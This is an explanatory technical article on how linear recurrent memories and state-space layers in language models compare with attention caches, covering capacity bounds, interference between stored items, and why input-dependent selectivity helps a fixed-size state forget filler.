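# Selectivity in linear recurrent memories: why a fixed-size state must learn what to forget

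## Two ways to remember a sequence: a growing cache and a fixed state

A language model generates text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and to do this well it needs a record of the text so far. Two designs for that record are widely used. Softmax attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, keeps a separate entry for every piece, so its memory grows with the text. A linear recurrent memory uses each new piece to update a set of numbers, its *state*, which stays the same size however long the text gets. Several current large models combine the two kinds of layer, and *SinkState* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.3-Flash as leading examples.

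A memory of fixed size must lose some information as the text gets longer. *Selectivity* means that the current input determines what enters the state, what stays and what is removed. Gu and Dao (2023) proposed it in *Mamba* as a fundamental principle for building sequence models.

### Tokens, queries, keys and values

The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, in which each layer uses attention to move information between positions and another part to process each position on its own. A last step converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

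An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors. The *key* works as a label, the *value* is the content filed under that label, and the *query* is a pattern to compare with the labels. These glosses are loose, since training sets the matrices and nobody assigns the vectors a meaning. For token t, the layer's output o_t is a weighted average of the values so far:

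```
o_t = Σ_{i≤t} w_{t,i} v_i

w_{t,i} = exp(q_t·k_i / √d) / Σ_{j≤t} exp(q_t·k_j / √d)
```

The dot product q_t·k_i of the current query with an earlier key is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The exponential makes every score positive and exaggerates the gaps between scores, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Together these operations are called the *softmax*. The factor √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing with d. The sum runs only over i ≤ t because each token's output must not depend on later tokens. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called *heads*, in parallel, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values.

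### The key-value cache

Since no later token can affect an earlier position, the keys and values of past tokens never change. A model that generates text therefore computes them once and stores them in the *key-value cache*. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, describes the resulting pattern: each token adds its entry a single time, and every later step reads the entire cache. The size follows from a short product:

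```
bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number × tokens
```

*Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates the cache size for Vicuna-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 32 heads of width 128. Each head in each layer stores one key and one value per token, and each number takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, so one token takes 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or half a megabyte. Ten thousand tokens take 5.2 GB. Beyond roughly 27,000 tokens, the cache would be larger than the model, whose seven billion parameters take about 14 GB at the same precision.

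Newer designs store less per token. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key-value head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers like Vicuna but only 8 key-value heads, and *KV-LTM* (2026) puts the model's cache at 131,072 bytes per token, a quarter of Vicuna's. DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed vector per token in each layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that this takes 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for LLaMA-3.1 405B. In all these designs, the cache still grows linearly with the length of the text. Llama-3-70B also uses grouped-query attention, and Singh puts its cache at 42 GB for a single text of 128,000 tokens.

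All these variants use *exact storage*, meaning that each token keeps its own entry, unmixed with the others. The storage is exact only in this sense, since the entry holds vectors that the layer computed from the token, and a model may store them at low precision or in compressed form. Reading can also blur the entries together, because the output is an average over many values. But adding token 5,001 doesn't change the entry for token 12, and a later query can still single that entry out.

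### Removing the softmax

Linear attention gives up the separate entries. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) derived it in *Transformers are RNNs*, and the argument takes only a few lines. Write attention with a general similarity function in place of the exponential:

```
o_t = Σ_{i≤t} sim(q_t, k_i) v_i / Σ_{i≤t} sim(q_t, k_i)
```

Softmax attention is the case sim(q, k) = exp(q·k / √d). The exponential acts on the finished dot product, so the layer cannot evaluate it until the query exists, and every key has to wait in storage until then. Suppose instead that the similarity splits into a function φ of the query and the same function of the key, so that sim(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k). The top of the fraction becomes

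```
Σ_{i≤t} (φ(q_t)·φ(k_i)) v_i = (Σ_{i≤t} φ(k_i) v_i^T)^T φ(q_t)
```

The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum. What remains in the brackets involves only keys and values. Each product φ(k_i) v_i^T is a matrix, an *outer product*, whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of φ(k_i) times the b-th number of v_i. The layer can add up these matrices as the tokens arrive, long before it knows what the queries will be. The bottom of the fraction gives way to the same step and needs only a running sum z_t of the vectors φ(k_i):

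```
S_t = S_{t-1} + φ(k_t) v_t^T
z_t = z_{t-1} + φ(k_t)
o_t = S_t^T φ(q_t) / (z_t·φ(q_t))
```

Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a simple φ that keeps every similarity positive. They also noted that the φ for the exponential has infinitely many components, so no finite matrix S can reproduce softmax attention exactly. Linear attention is therefore a different function from softmax attention, and a model must learn to use it.

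Later designs mostly simplify further. They treat φ as part of how the layer produces q and k, and they drop the division by z_t. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, note that earlier researchers had found this division unstable and had put a normalisation layer after the attention layer. Two lines are left, in the notation of Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*:

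```
S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T
o_t = S_t^T q_t
```

The read expands to o_t = Σ_{i≤t} (q_t·k_i) v_i. Every past value still contributes, but its weight is now the raw dot product of its key with the query.

### Three tokens in one sum

A small case shows what happened to the entries. Let the keys and values have two numbers each, and let the first two tokens be

```
k_1 = (1, 0),  v_1 = (3, 1)
k_2 = (0, 1),  v_2 = (2, 5)

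S_2 = | 3  1 |
      | 2  5 |
```

The two keys are perpendicular, so each value sits in its own row. The query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), which is v_1 without error. Now a third token arrives with k_3 = (0.6, 0.8) and v_3 = (10, 0). Its outer product has rows (6, 0) and (8, 0), and the state becomes

```
S_3 = |  9  1 |
      | 10  5 |
```

The query (1, 0) now returns (9, 1). The extra 6 is the overlap between the first and third keys, 0.6, times the 10 in the third value. S_3 does not record that the 9 is the sum of a 3 and a 6. Two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (9, 1) and (10, 5) would have produced the same matrix, so every query would return the same result for both sequences.

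Softmax attention on the same three tokens can also return a mixture. If we omit the √d scaling for simplicity, the query (1, 0) returns about (5.12, 1.39), in which the third token weighs heavily. A longer query sharpens the weights. The query (20, 0) returns (3.00, 1.00) to two decimals, because the cache still holds v_1 separately. Applying the same long query to S_3 gives (180, 20), which is the earlier mixture multiplied by twenty. Attention computes a new mixture at each read, whereas the recurrent state mixes the values permanently when they are written. How much a state can hold before such errors become too large depends on its size and on the keys.

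### One form for the whole family

Plain linear attention keeps the old state whole and adds to it. Its successors change how much they keep and how strongly they write, and almost all fit one pattern:

```
new state = (what is kept of the old state) + (what is written)

S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_t^T
o_t = S_t^T q_t
```

The matrix A_t determines what is kept from the old state, and the number β_t is the *write strength*. In linear attention, A_t leaves the old state unchanged and β_t is 1. If A_t is a number between 0 and 1, the whole old state fades a little at each token. A_t can also be a matrix that erases whatever the state holds under the current key. In *LinQuant*, Tumma, Nazari and colleagues (2026) write Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and several related models as a common equation of this kind, with separate terms for decay, write strength and erasure by key.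 Like Jiang and colleagues, they transpose the state, using v_t k_t^T in place of k_t v_t^T, which doesn't change its content.

"Linear" here means that the update only multiplies the old state S_{t-1} and adds to it. A_t, β_t and the three vectors may depend on the current token in complicated ways.

Much of this literature uses another notation, which comes from control engineering. A *state-space model* in the classical sense has one equation for how a hidden state evolves and a second for how observations arise from it. Lin and Michailidis (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models*, trace the linear version to Kalman's work of 1960 and date its use as a building block inside neural networks to about 2021. As a network layer it reads

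```
h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t^T h_t
```

where x_t is a single number, one *channel* of the token's vector, and h_t is a list of N numbers. A head with P channels has P such lists, and side by side they form an N × P matrix, which is S_t. Dao and Gu worked out the correspondence with attention:

| Role | Attention notation | State-space notation |
|---|---|---|
| Where to write | key k_t | B_t |
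| What to write | value v_t | input x_t |
| What to read | query q_t | C_t |
| What to keep | decay on the old state | A_t |
| The memory | S_t | h_t, one column per channel |

The write strength β_t has no separate row because B_t includes it. The match is closest for Mamba-2, where A_t is one number shared by a whole head. In the original Mamba, every channel has its own A_t, so the columns of the state fade at different rates. The original papers often use "state size" to mean N alone, but below it means the number of entries in the state, which is N × P for each head.

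A third name is *linear RNN*. A recurrent neural network (RNN) is any network that carries a hidden state from step to step. Classical RNNs pass that state through a nonlinear function at each step, and linear RNNs omit that function. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups RNNs, linear attention and state-space models as "recurrent sequence memory". The three names reflect a design's origin more than what it does, and the distinctions between them have largely disappeared.

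### What each design costs

The table below compares the main resource requirements for one head with keys and values of width d. The last two rows omit constant factors.

| | Softmax attention | Linear recurrent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored after t tokens | 2td | d² |
| Work to generate the next token | td | d² |
| Work to train on a text of T tokens | T²d | Td² |

With d = 128, the state has 16,384 entries, as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens. The proportions are similar in whole models. Jiang and colleagues count 21 Mamba-2 layers in Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, each with 96 heads whose states measure 80 × 128. Together, these states hold 20.6 million numbers, which take up 41 MB at two bytes each, regardless of the text's length. Vicuna's cache exceeds 41 MB before the 80th token.

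A recurrent layer does the same amount of work at every step, but that amount can be large because the layer has to read and rewrite its entire state each time. A cache entry stays unchanged once written. Jiang and colleagues found that when a server handles many texts at once, reading and writing the state makes up most of the work of generation. Attention is more efficient on short texts. The fixed state has the advantage on long ones, and models that mix the two designs get part of that advantage. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, 48 with a fixed state and 16 that add to a cache. Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026) calculate in *Minima-KV* that this cache takes up 8 GiB for 128K tokens. Sixty-four attention layers of the same shape would need 32 GiB.

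Training used to be the strongest argument against recurrence. A classical RNN must finish one token before it starts the next, and Vaswani and colleagues gave this as a main reason for dropping recurrence altogether, since attention handles all positions of a training text at once. A linear update escapes the problem because the effect of the old state and the effect of new tokens simply add. The usual method cuts the text into chunks. Stack a chunk's queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and let S be the state that arrives from the previous chunk. For plain linear attention the chunk's outputs and the outgoing state are

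```
O = Q S + mask(Q K^T) V
S_next = S + K^T V
```

where the mask zeroes every pair in which the key comes after the query. The first term of O reads the past through the state. The second is ordinary attention within the chunk, minus the softmax. Both are large matrix products, the operation that graphics processors do fastest, and only S has to pass from chunk to chunk in order. Dao and Gu's version of this algorithm drew level with FlashAttention-2, a highly tuned implementation of softmax attention, at about 2,000 tokens and ran six times faster at 16,000.

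On long texts, the fixed state uses less memory and compute, so the open issue is quality. Gu and Dao describe the trade-off in terms of compression. Attention works well but uses a lot of memory and compute because it does not compress its context at all, while a recurrent model is only as good as what its state has kept. The plain sum S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T compresses crudely. It never removes anything, and only the lengths of the key and value control how strongly a token enters. Page numbers and repeated boilerplate are added to the same d² numbers as a name needed to answer a question ten thousand tokens later.

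## What a fixed-size state can hold, and what irrelevant input costs it

A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values. If a model can receive more than 2^b different texts, at least two of them must leave it in the same state. As in the three-token example, the model then produces the same outputs for both texts when the same continuation follows them. This holds for any update rule, however well the model is trained.

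At 16-bit precision, the state of one head with d = 128 is 262,144 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000), so the head cannot distinguish all sequences of more than about 17,500 random tokens. Ordinary text needs fewer bits per token, because most random sequences never occur in it.

### Copying a random string

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) turns the counting argument into a theorem. It defines a fixed-state model broadly, as a finite set of states, a rule that turns the current state and the next token into a new state, and a rule that turns a state into an output token. Neither rule has to be linear, and the theorem allows any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token.

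The task is to copy. The model reads L tokens, each one an independent and uniformly random choice from D possibilities, then a marker, and must then reproduce the string. If |S| is the number of possible states,

```
probability of a perfect copy ≤ |S| / D^L
```

After the marker, the model receives no input except its own outputs, so its state at the marker determines the whole string it writes. With |S| possible states, the model can therefore write at most |S| of the D^L equally likely strings.

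Every missing bit halves the best possible success rate, so a state that is 10 bits too small can copy at most one string in 1,024. A copy succeeds only if every token is correct, so a model can fail on nearly every string and still get most tokens right.

Attention is subject to the same limit, but its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer Transformer that copies random strings with small error. At each step, it finds where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the input and outputs the token that follows them. Its stored keys and values grow in proportion to the length of the string, apart from logarithmic factors, and the theorem implies that no model can copy as accurately with much less memory.

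Practical states are often far larger than the theorem requires. A thousand 32-bit numbers have room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, the longest of which contained about 1,410 bits. Their Mamba model had 24 layers of width 1,024 with 32 state entries per channel, so its state contained at least 786,000 numbers. Lack of space therefore cannot explain why it needed about 100 times as many training examples as the Transformers.

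### From whole strings to facts

In copying, every token matters and forgetting can only hurt. Most uses of memory are less demanding. *Associative recall* asks for the value that followed a given key earlier in the text. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, analyses a version with n key-value pairs scattered among random filler. At the end, the model receives one of the keys and must return its value. If the state has at most q bits and the model answers each possible query correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, then

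```
n ≤ q / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)
```

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The proof compares two amounts of information. A state of q bits can carry at most q bits of information about the n values. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, turns accuracy into a minimum amount of information: to name one of V equally likely values with probability 1 − ε, a model needs at least (1 − ε) log₂ V − 1 bits. The values are independent of each other, so these requirements add up.

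For the 128 × 128 head at 16-bit precision, with V = 32,000 and 99% accuracy, the limit is about 19,000 facts. The bound counts only information that might be queried later, regardless of the length of the text or the amount of filler, so in principle a model can read any amount of filler without reducing the number of facts it can hold.

The "triangle" in the title consists of three properties that no model can combine: constant work per token as the text grows, a state of fixed size, and recall of a number of facts that grows in proportion to the text. The last two are incompatible however much the model computes, so the proof doesn't use the limit on work and the trade-off isn't three-way, despite the name. Zhou's example of a model that gives up only constant work keeps the other two properties by rereading the whole text from outside storage, which doesn't count as part of the state.

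The theorem assumes that a state depends only on past tokens and that the update is numerically stable. Stability rules out schemes that store unlimited information in the digits of one real number. The formula is informative only when (1 − ε) log₂ V is greater than 1, and even then the bound it gives can be very loose. One of Zhou's worked examples gives a small two-layer model a ceiling of 18,724 pairs at a vocabulary of 32, although the task requires distinct keys and so allows at most 32 pairs.

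### How stored items disturb each other

These bounds hold even for a model that uses every bit of its state perfectly. A linear recurrent memory uses its state much less efficiently, because overlapping keys mix the stored values. The resulting error is called *interference*, and a short calculation shows how fast it grows.

Suppose a layer has written m items at full strength and never erased anything. A query equal to the key k_j returns

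```
read = v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_j·k_i) v_i
```

The first term is the right answer and the sum is the error. Suppose the keys are independent random unit vectors in d dimensions, and the values also have length 1. An overlap k_j·k_i is positive as often as negative, so its average is zero. If we rotate the axes so that k_j lies along the first one, the overlap is the first coordinate of k_i. The squares of k_i's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/d.

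The squared length of the error contains one such term for every other item. It also contains cross terms between pairs of items, but these average to zero because the overlaps are independent. What remains is

```
expected squared error = (m − 1) / d
```

If the layer writes item i with strength β_i instead of 1, that item contributes β_i²/d. Take d = 128 and a text with 16 facts, and add 2,000 tokens of filler:

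| Written besides the fact in question | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 15 other facts | 0.12 |
| 15 facts and 2,000 filler tokens at strength 1 | 15.7 |
| 15 facts and 2,000 filler tokens at strength 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 15 facts and 2,000 filler tokens at strength 0.01 | 0.12 |

When filler is written at full strength, the typical error is about four times as long as the value. Filler has the same effect before or after the facts, because the state is a plain sum. The gate doesn't have to close completely, because the squared error from filler scales with the square of the write strength. Writing filler at a tenth of full strength removes 99% of that squared error.

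Trained keys are not random, so they can interfere less or more than the table suggests. Up to 128 keys could be exactly perpendicular and not interfere with each other. Filler that resembles the facts does more harm than random filler. For example, a distractor whose key overlaps the query by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error, the same amount as 32 items with random keys.

### Three ways to limit the damage

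A layer can refuse the write, as in the last row of the table. This requires the layer to recognise filler when it arrives.

The layer can also write now and erase later, but this works only if it can remove the filler without removing the facts. Multiplying the whole state by 0.5 halves both, so the ratio of error to answer stays the same. This helps only facts written afterward. To remove filler while keeping an older fact, the layer must be able to erase what is stored under particular keys or in particular parts of the state.

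The remaining option is to write filler in directions that queries don't use. If filler keys are perpendicular to every query, their values never appear in a read, even though they stay in the state. Plain linear attention can do this without a gate, because its keys already depend on the token. However, this leaves fewer dimensions for facts. If filler takes up 64 of the 128, the facts share the other 64, and the error from 15 other facts doubles to 0.23. If all filler can share one key, it takes up only one dimension.

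The separation must also be precise, because the unwanted content accumulates. Suppose 2,000 filler tokens share one key and a query overlaps that key by only 0.01. If the filler values point in random directions, they add about 0.2 to the squared error. If the values are all the same, as they might be for a repeated line of boilerplate, they add 400.

### Recall as hashing

Recall can still succeed when the error is longer than the answer, because a model only has to pick the right token from a list, not reproduce its vector exactly. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how large a state this requires. They trained small models on *multi-query associative recall* (MQAR), in which many of the keys from an initial list of key-value pairs return later as queries. Their theory covers a simplified Mamba layer without gates or nonlinear functions,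 which amounts to linear attention after a short convolution that mixes each token's vector with the previous token's.

The layer solves the task in these steps:

1. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of D numbers.
2. The convolution puts the previous token's vector next to the current one. When a value arrives, its key is therefore available at the same position.
3. A second matrix compresses the previous token's vector to N numbers, which serve as the key, and the layer adds the outer product of key and value to the state.
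4. When a key returns as a query, the layer compresses it in the same way and multiplies it with the state.
5. The model compares the result with the embeddings of all V tokens and outputs the best match.

Koren and colleagues call this hashing, after the hash tables programmers use to file records under short codes. Unlike ordinary hash codes, which scatter similar inputs, this compression approximately preserves dot products. With one dimension per token, all V tokens could have perpendicular vectors and recall would be perfect. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that V vectors can be nearly perpendicular in a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of V.

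The trained weights don't show these steps directly, because many different sets of matrices have the same effect. Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied the matrices together and examined how the products acted on pairs of tokens. As predicted, the products matched queries against previous tokens and took outputs from current tokens. The state looked random, but when the researchers projected it back onto the vocabulary, they recovered the table of stored facts. Without the convolution, recall failed completely.

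Both compressions add noise. In the final comparison, the right token scores about 1 and all others about 0. Each stored fact adds a random error to every score, with a variance of 1/N from the overlap of keys times 1/D from the overlap of values. For N_f facts the total variance is N_f/(ND). The right token wins if it beats the largest of V noisy scores, and the largest of V normally distributed numbers typically lies about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above the mean. This gives

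```
probability of recall ≈ Φ( √(ND / N_f) − √(2 ln V) )
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Recall becomes likely once ND exceeds 2 N_f ln V. The product of embedding width and state width must therefore grow as the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary. A guarantee for every possible text costs more: if all the errors pushed the same way, √(ND) itself would have to grow as N_f log V. In a typical text most of them cancel.

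According to the formula, recall of 16 facts is practically certain with a 128 × 128 state and a vocabulary of 8,192. If the layer also writes 2,000 filler tokens at full strength, the probability drops to about 8%. At a strength of 0.1, the filler has no noticeable effect.

Koren and colleagues also proved a lower bound, using the same kind of information argument as Zhou. A state of S entries with b bits each can support recall of N_f facts only if bS grows at least as fast as N_f log V. At a fixed precision, the state size that the hashing method requires grows at the same rate as this bound, so a better design of fixed-size memory could improve only the constant factor.

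The experiments varied N and D over a grid and kept the best of several training runs at each point, to measure capacity rather than ease of training. With a small correction to the formula, the accuracies lay close to a single curve. Full Mamba, with its gates and nonlinear functions, followed the same curve if each fact was assumed to cause about half as much noise, a factor the researchers chose to fit the data. Stacked layers pooled their states, so one layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3 all reached about 38% accuracy. The fit was looser at larger scale, with vocabularies of up to 50,000 and contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, where accuracy fell faster with vocabulary size than the formula predicts.

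These models also used directions that queries do not point in. The convolution joins every token to its predecessor, so in a list of pairs half of the writes join a value to the *next* fact's key, which no query needs. Koren and colleagues found that training had separated key and value vectors into perpendicular subspaces, which keeps these accidental pairs out of the answers. A version with hand-designed random weights lacked this separation, and its noise variance was twice as high.

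### How much trained layers hold

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured capacity directly, using MQAR with a vocabulary of 8,192, half of it for keys and half for values. With a state of 1,024 entries, plain linear attention and DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, retrieved close to 32 pairs. With 256 and 4,096 entries, the ratio stayed at about one retrieved pair for every 32 entries. Gated variants reached similar numbers but took longer to train. Accuracy fell smoothly as the list grew, as it would with interference, whereas a store with a fixed number of slots would show a sharp cutoff.

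Other features of the model mattered much less. Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the parameter count from 0.27 to 4.4 million, the number of heads from 1 to 16, and the shape of each head from four times as wide as tall to four times as tall as wide. At a given state size, most configurations stayed near the same ratio. The exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some lopsided layouts with few heads. This is consistent with the noise calculation. When a layer splits its state among several heads, each head's read becomes noisier, but the final comparison adds up the evidence from all of them. With random keys and values, the total variance is N_f/S in every layout, where S is the number of entries in the whole state.

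With a vocabulary of 32,768, the ratio was one pair per 36 entries. The researchers therefore predicted that a single layer of their language models, with 131,072 entries, could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. They tested this by training such layers on gradually longer lists. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

These figures agree closely with the hashing formula. If S replaces ND, the expected number of correct answers is N_f times the probability of recall, which peaks at S/32.3 for a vocabulary of 8,192 and at S/36.5 for 32,768. For 4,096 pairs in the large layer, the formula gives about 3,540. Some of this agreement must be luck, because √(2 ln V) somewhat overstates the largest of V random scores and trained keys need not behave like random ones. But the agreement supports the view that overlap between stored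 items is what limits these layers.

The measurements also show how far the layers fall below the counting limit. A value from a list of 4,096 carries 12 bits. The figures in the table cover only the information in the values, assuming that half of the vocabulary serves as values in every recall test.

| Test by Lindqvist and Orvieto | Items retrieved | Bits per item | Bits per state entry |
|---|---|---|---|
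| Recall, vocabulary 8,192 | S/32 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Recall, vocabulary 32,768 | S/36 | 14 | 0.39 |
| Recall, one large DeltaNet layer | 3,442 with S = 131,072 | 14 | 0.37 |
| Copying random tokens, vocabulary 4,096 | S/30 | 12 | 0.40 |

An entry at 16-bit precision could hold 16 bits, about 40 times as much. If the number of bits were the only limit, the large layer could hold about 150,000 values. Higher precision would not close this gap, because the noise comes from overlap between items, not from rounding. In the hashing formula, storage approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per entry, as the vocabulary grows, whatever the precision. A linear memory's practical limit is therefore much lower than the theorems require, though it scales in the same way.

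### When a model must forget

A recurrent model with a fixed-size state can't retain everything from an unlimited text, but it may not need to forget anything from a text of a given length. A layer that can retrieve 3,600 pairs has room for every pair in a context of 4,096 tokens, which contains at most 2,048, so discarding any of them could only lose information. A context of 128,000 tokens could contain 64,000 pairs, and the same layer would have to exclude or forget about 94% of them. A model with 20 such layers might hold around 70,000 pairs if the layers pooled their states perfectly, as they did in Koren and colleagues' small tests. It would then reach its limit at a much longer context, although a language model also needs its state for things other than pairs of tokens and may leave much of this capacity unused.

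The proportion of irrelevant input matters as much as the length. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for tokens that complete a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the same context, where recall should help most. In their sample of educational web text, only 1.7% of tokens qualified. If a layer could store only the information needed for these tokens, it would have room to spare even on a very long text. But when a rare pair first appears, there is little sign of whether it will return.

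An experiment by Jelassi and colleagues shows how much it matters whether a model knows what to look for before it reads the input. They trained models to find a short sequence in a string of up to 30 tokens and output what followed it. When the sequence came after the string, the model had to store the whole string, and Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those it had trained on. When the sequence came first, the model could hold it in its state, compare each new token with it and ignore whatever didn't match. Mamba's accuracy then stayed perfect on longer strings.

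## Why a fixed rate of forgetting cannot separate signal from filler

The state-space models that entered deep learning around 2021 could not adjust their forgetting to the input. They were *time-invariant*, meaning that the matrices A, B and C, which determine what a layer keeps, writes and reads, were learned in training and then stayed the same at every token. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language often requires retention that depends on content.

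### One kernel for every input

If we start from an empty state and apply the update h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t again and again, the output becomes a weighted sum of all inputs so far:

```
y_t = Σ_{i≤t} K_{t-i} x_i        K_j = C^T A^j B
```

K_j is the weight of a token that arrived j steps ago. The list K_0, K_1, K_2, … is the layer's *kernel*, and applying the same kernel at every position is a *convolution*. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) notes that every linear time-invariant layer has this form. A token's content affects x_i but not K_{t-i}, so the weight depends only on the token's age.

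State-space models kept their coefficients constant for speed. A simple recurrent implementation stores a state for every training token, which takes N times as much space as the layer's input if each channel has N state entries. Constant coefficients let the layer run as a convolution instead, without computing the states. The layer computes its kernel once, and the fast Fourier transform applies it to T tokens in roughly T log T steps. For 16,384 tokens, that is about 229,000 steps, compared with 268 million for T². According to Gu and Dao, the convolution allowed state-space models to use 10 to 100 state entries per channel without becoming slower.

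S4, introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), has a convolutional form, which models of this type usually use for training, and a recurrent form, which they usually use to generate text. S4D is a version with a diagonal A, so each state entry has its own constant decay. *Global convolutions* such as Hyena have no A, B or C. A small network produces Hyena's kernel directly, so Hyena loses the efficient recurrent form. As *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) points out, if the coefficients depend on the token, no single kernel describes the layer, so it can't be computed as a convolution using Fourier transforms.

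### A fact and 500 filler tokens

Suppose the state is a single number with a constant decay a, so that h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t. A fact of size 1 arrives, followed by 500 filler tokens that are each +1 or −1 at random. The fact then has weight a^500. The filler averages out to zero, but its typical size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights:

```
filler = √(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^998)
```

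With a = 0.99, the fact keeps a weight of 0.0066, while the filler has a typical size of 7.1, more than 1,000 times as large. With a = 1, the fact keeps its full weight, but the filler's typical size grows to 22.4. Faster forgetting shrinks the filler, but it shrinks the fact even more because the fact is older than the filler.

Never forgetting gives the best ratio when filler comes only after the fact, but not when filler also comes before it, as in most long texts. With a = 1, all the earlier filler stays in the state, so the ratio of fact to filler approaches zero as the text gets longer. The table shows the ratio when filler has been arriving for a very long time.

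| Decay a | Fact 5 tokens ago | Fact 50 tokens ago | Fact 500 tokens ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.002 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.086 | 0.0009 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.027 |

Each column has a different best decay. Fast forgetting loses old facts, and slow forgetting lets old filler outweigh recent facts. Even the best fixed decay for a gap of 500 tokens leaves the filler 37 times as large as the fact. A layer that could recognise and skip filler would keep the fact at full weight and store no filler.

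A token that arrived k steps ago contributes a share (1 − a²)a^(2k) of the state's average squared size. This share is largest when a² = k/(k+1), but the shares over all ages add up to 1 for any decay below 1, so improving memory at one age always worsens it at another. In *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) proved a more general result for linear networks. They added up the signal-to-noise ratio over all ages, relative to that of the input. The total is exactly 1 if the connection matrix is normal, as all diagonal matrices are, and at most N for any network of N neurons. Reaching N requires a hidden feedforward chain that amplifies the signal for about N steps.

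A real layer has many channels and can combine fast and slow decays. With several state entries per channel, the kernel can also rise and fall instead of only fading. S4 starts from matrices that summarise the whole input history as coefficients of polynomials. In *WaveSSM*, Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2026) argue that such a state can contain the whole history without making any part of it easy to retrieve, because every coefficient mixes inputs from all times. They tested this with 4,000 samples of noise in which random markers set off between 2 and 20 windows. At the end, the model had to add up the contents of the windows. Their own model, whose state entries each cover a limited stretch of time, had about a tenth of S4's error. But its coefficients do not depend on the content either, so although a better kernel can keep different times apart, it cannot keep a fact and discard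 the filler next to it.

Accumulated noise may also matter in real data. Gu and Dao trained small models on the human genome with contexts from 1,024 to about a million DNA bases, keeping the total training data constant. Mamba's predictions improved as the context grew, while those of HyenaDNA, which uses global convolutions, got worse. Gu and Dao attribute HyenaDNA's decline to its long kernel collecting noise from the entire sequence.

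### Copying with fixed and random spacing

In the classic copying task, a model reads some data tokens, waits through a fixed number of blanks, and then repeats the data in order. Each output token appeared in the input the same number of steps earlier, so a kernel with a 1 at that delay and zeros everywhere else solves the task without distinguishing data from blanks.

In *Gated Orthogonal Recurrent Units*, Jing, Gulcehre and colleagues (2017) compared plain copying with a "denoise" task, which hides 10 data symbols at random places in a noisy sequence of length 200. They tested nonlinear recurrent networks, including one that multiplies its state by a fixed matrix that preserves the state's length. This network learned plain copying within a few hundred training steps, while two gated networks, the LSTM and the GRU, never beat the baseline. On the denoise task, the GRU succeeded and the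 length-preserving network stayed at the baseline. A network that combined gates with a length-preserving matrix solved both tasks.

Jing and colleagues also examined the gates in a task that required counting unmatched parentheses among noise. In both the GRU and the combined design, the gate that preserves the old state rose to almost 1 when noise arrived, so the networks had learned to keep their state nearly unchanged during irrelevant input.

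Gu and Dao used a larger version of the denoise task under the name *selective copying*. The sequence has 4,096 tokens, of which 16 are data and the rest are filler, and the vocabulary has 16 symbols including the filler. They trained two-layer models with different sequence layers, some of them inside H3 or Mamba blocks, which add multiplications outside the recurrence. S6 is their name for S4 with input-dependent coefficients. These were the results in 2023:

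| Surrounding block | Sequence layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | S4 | 18.3% |
| None | S6 | 97.0% |
| H3 | S4 | 57.0% |
| H3 | Hyena | 30.1% |
| H3 | S6 | 99.7% |
| Mamba | S4 | 56.4% |
| Mamba | Hyena | 28.4% |
| Mamba | S6 | 99.8% |

Making the layer selective raised accuracy by 79 points without any surrounding block, while adding a block around S4 raised it by about 39.

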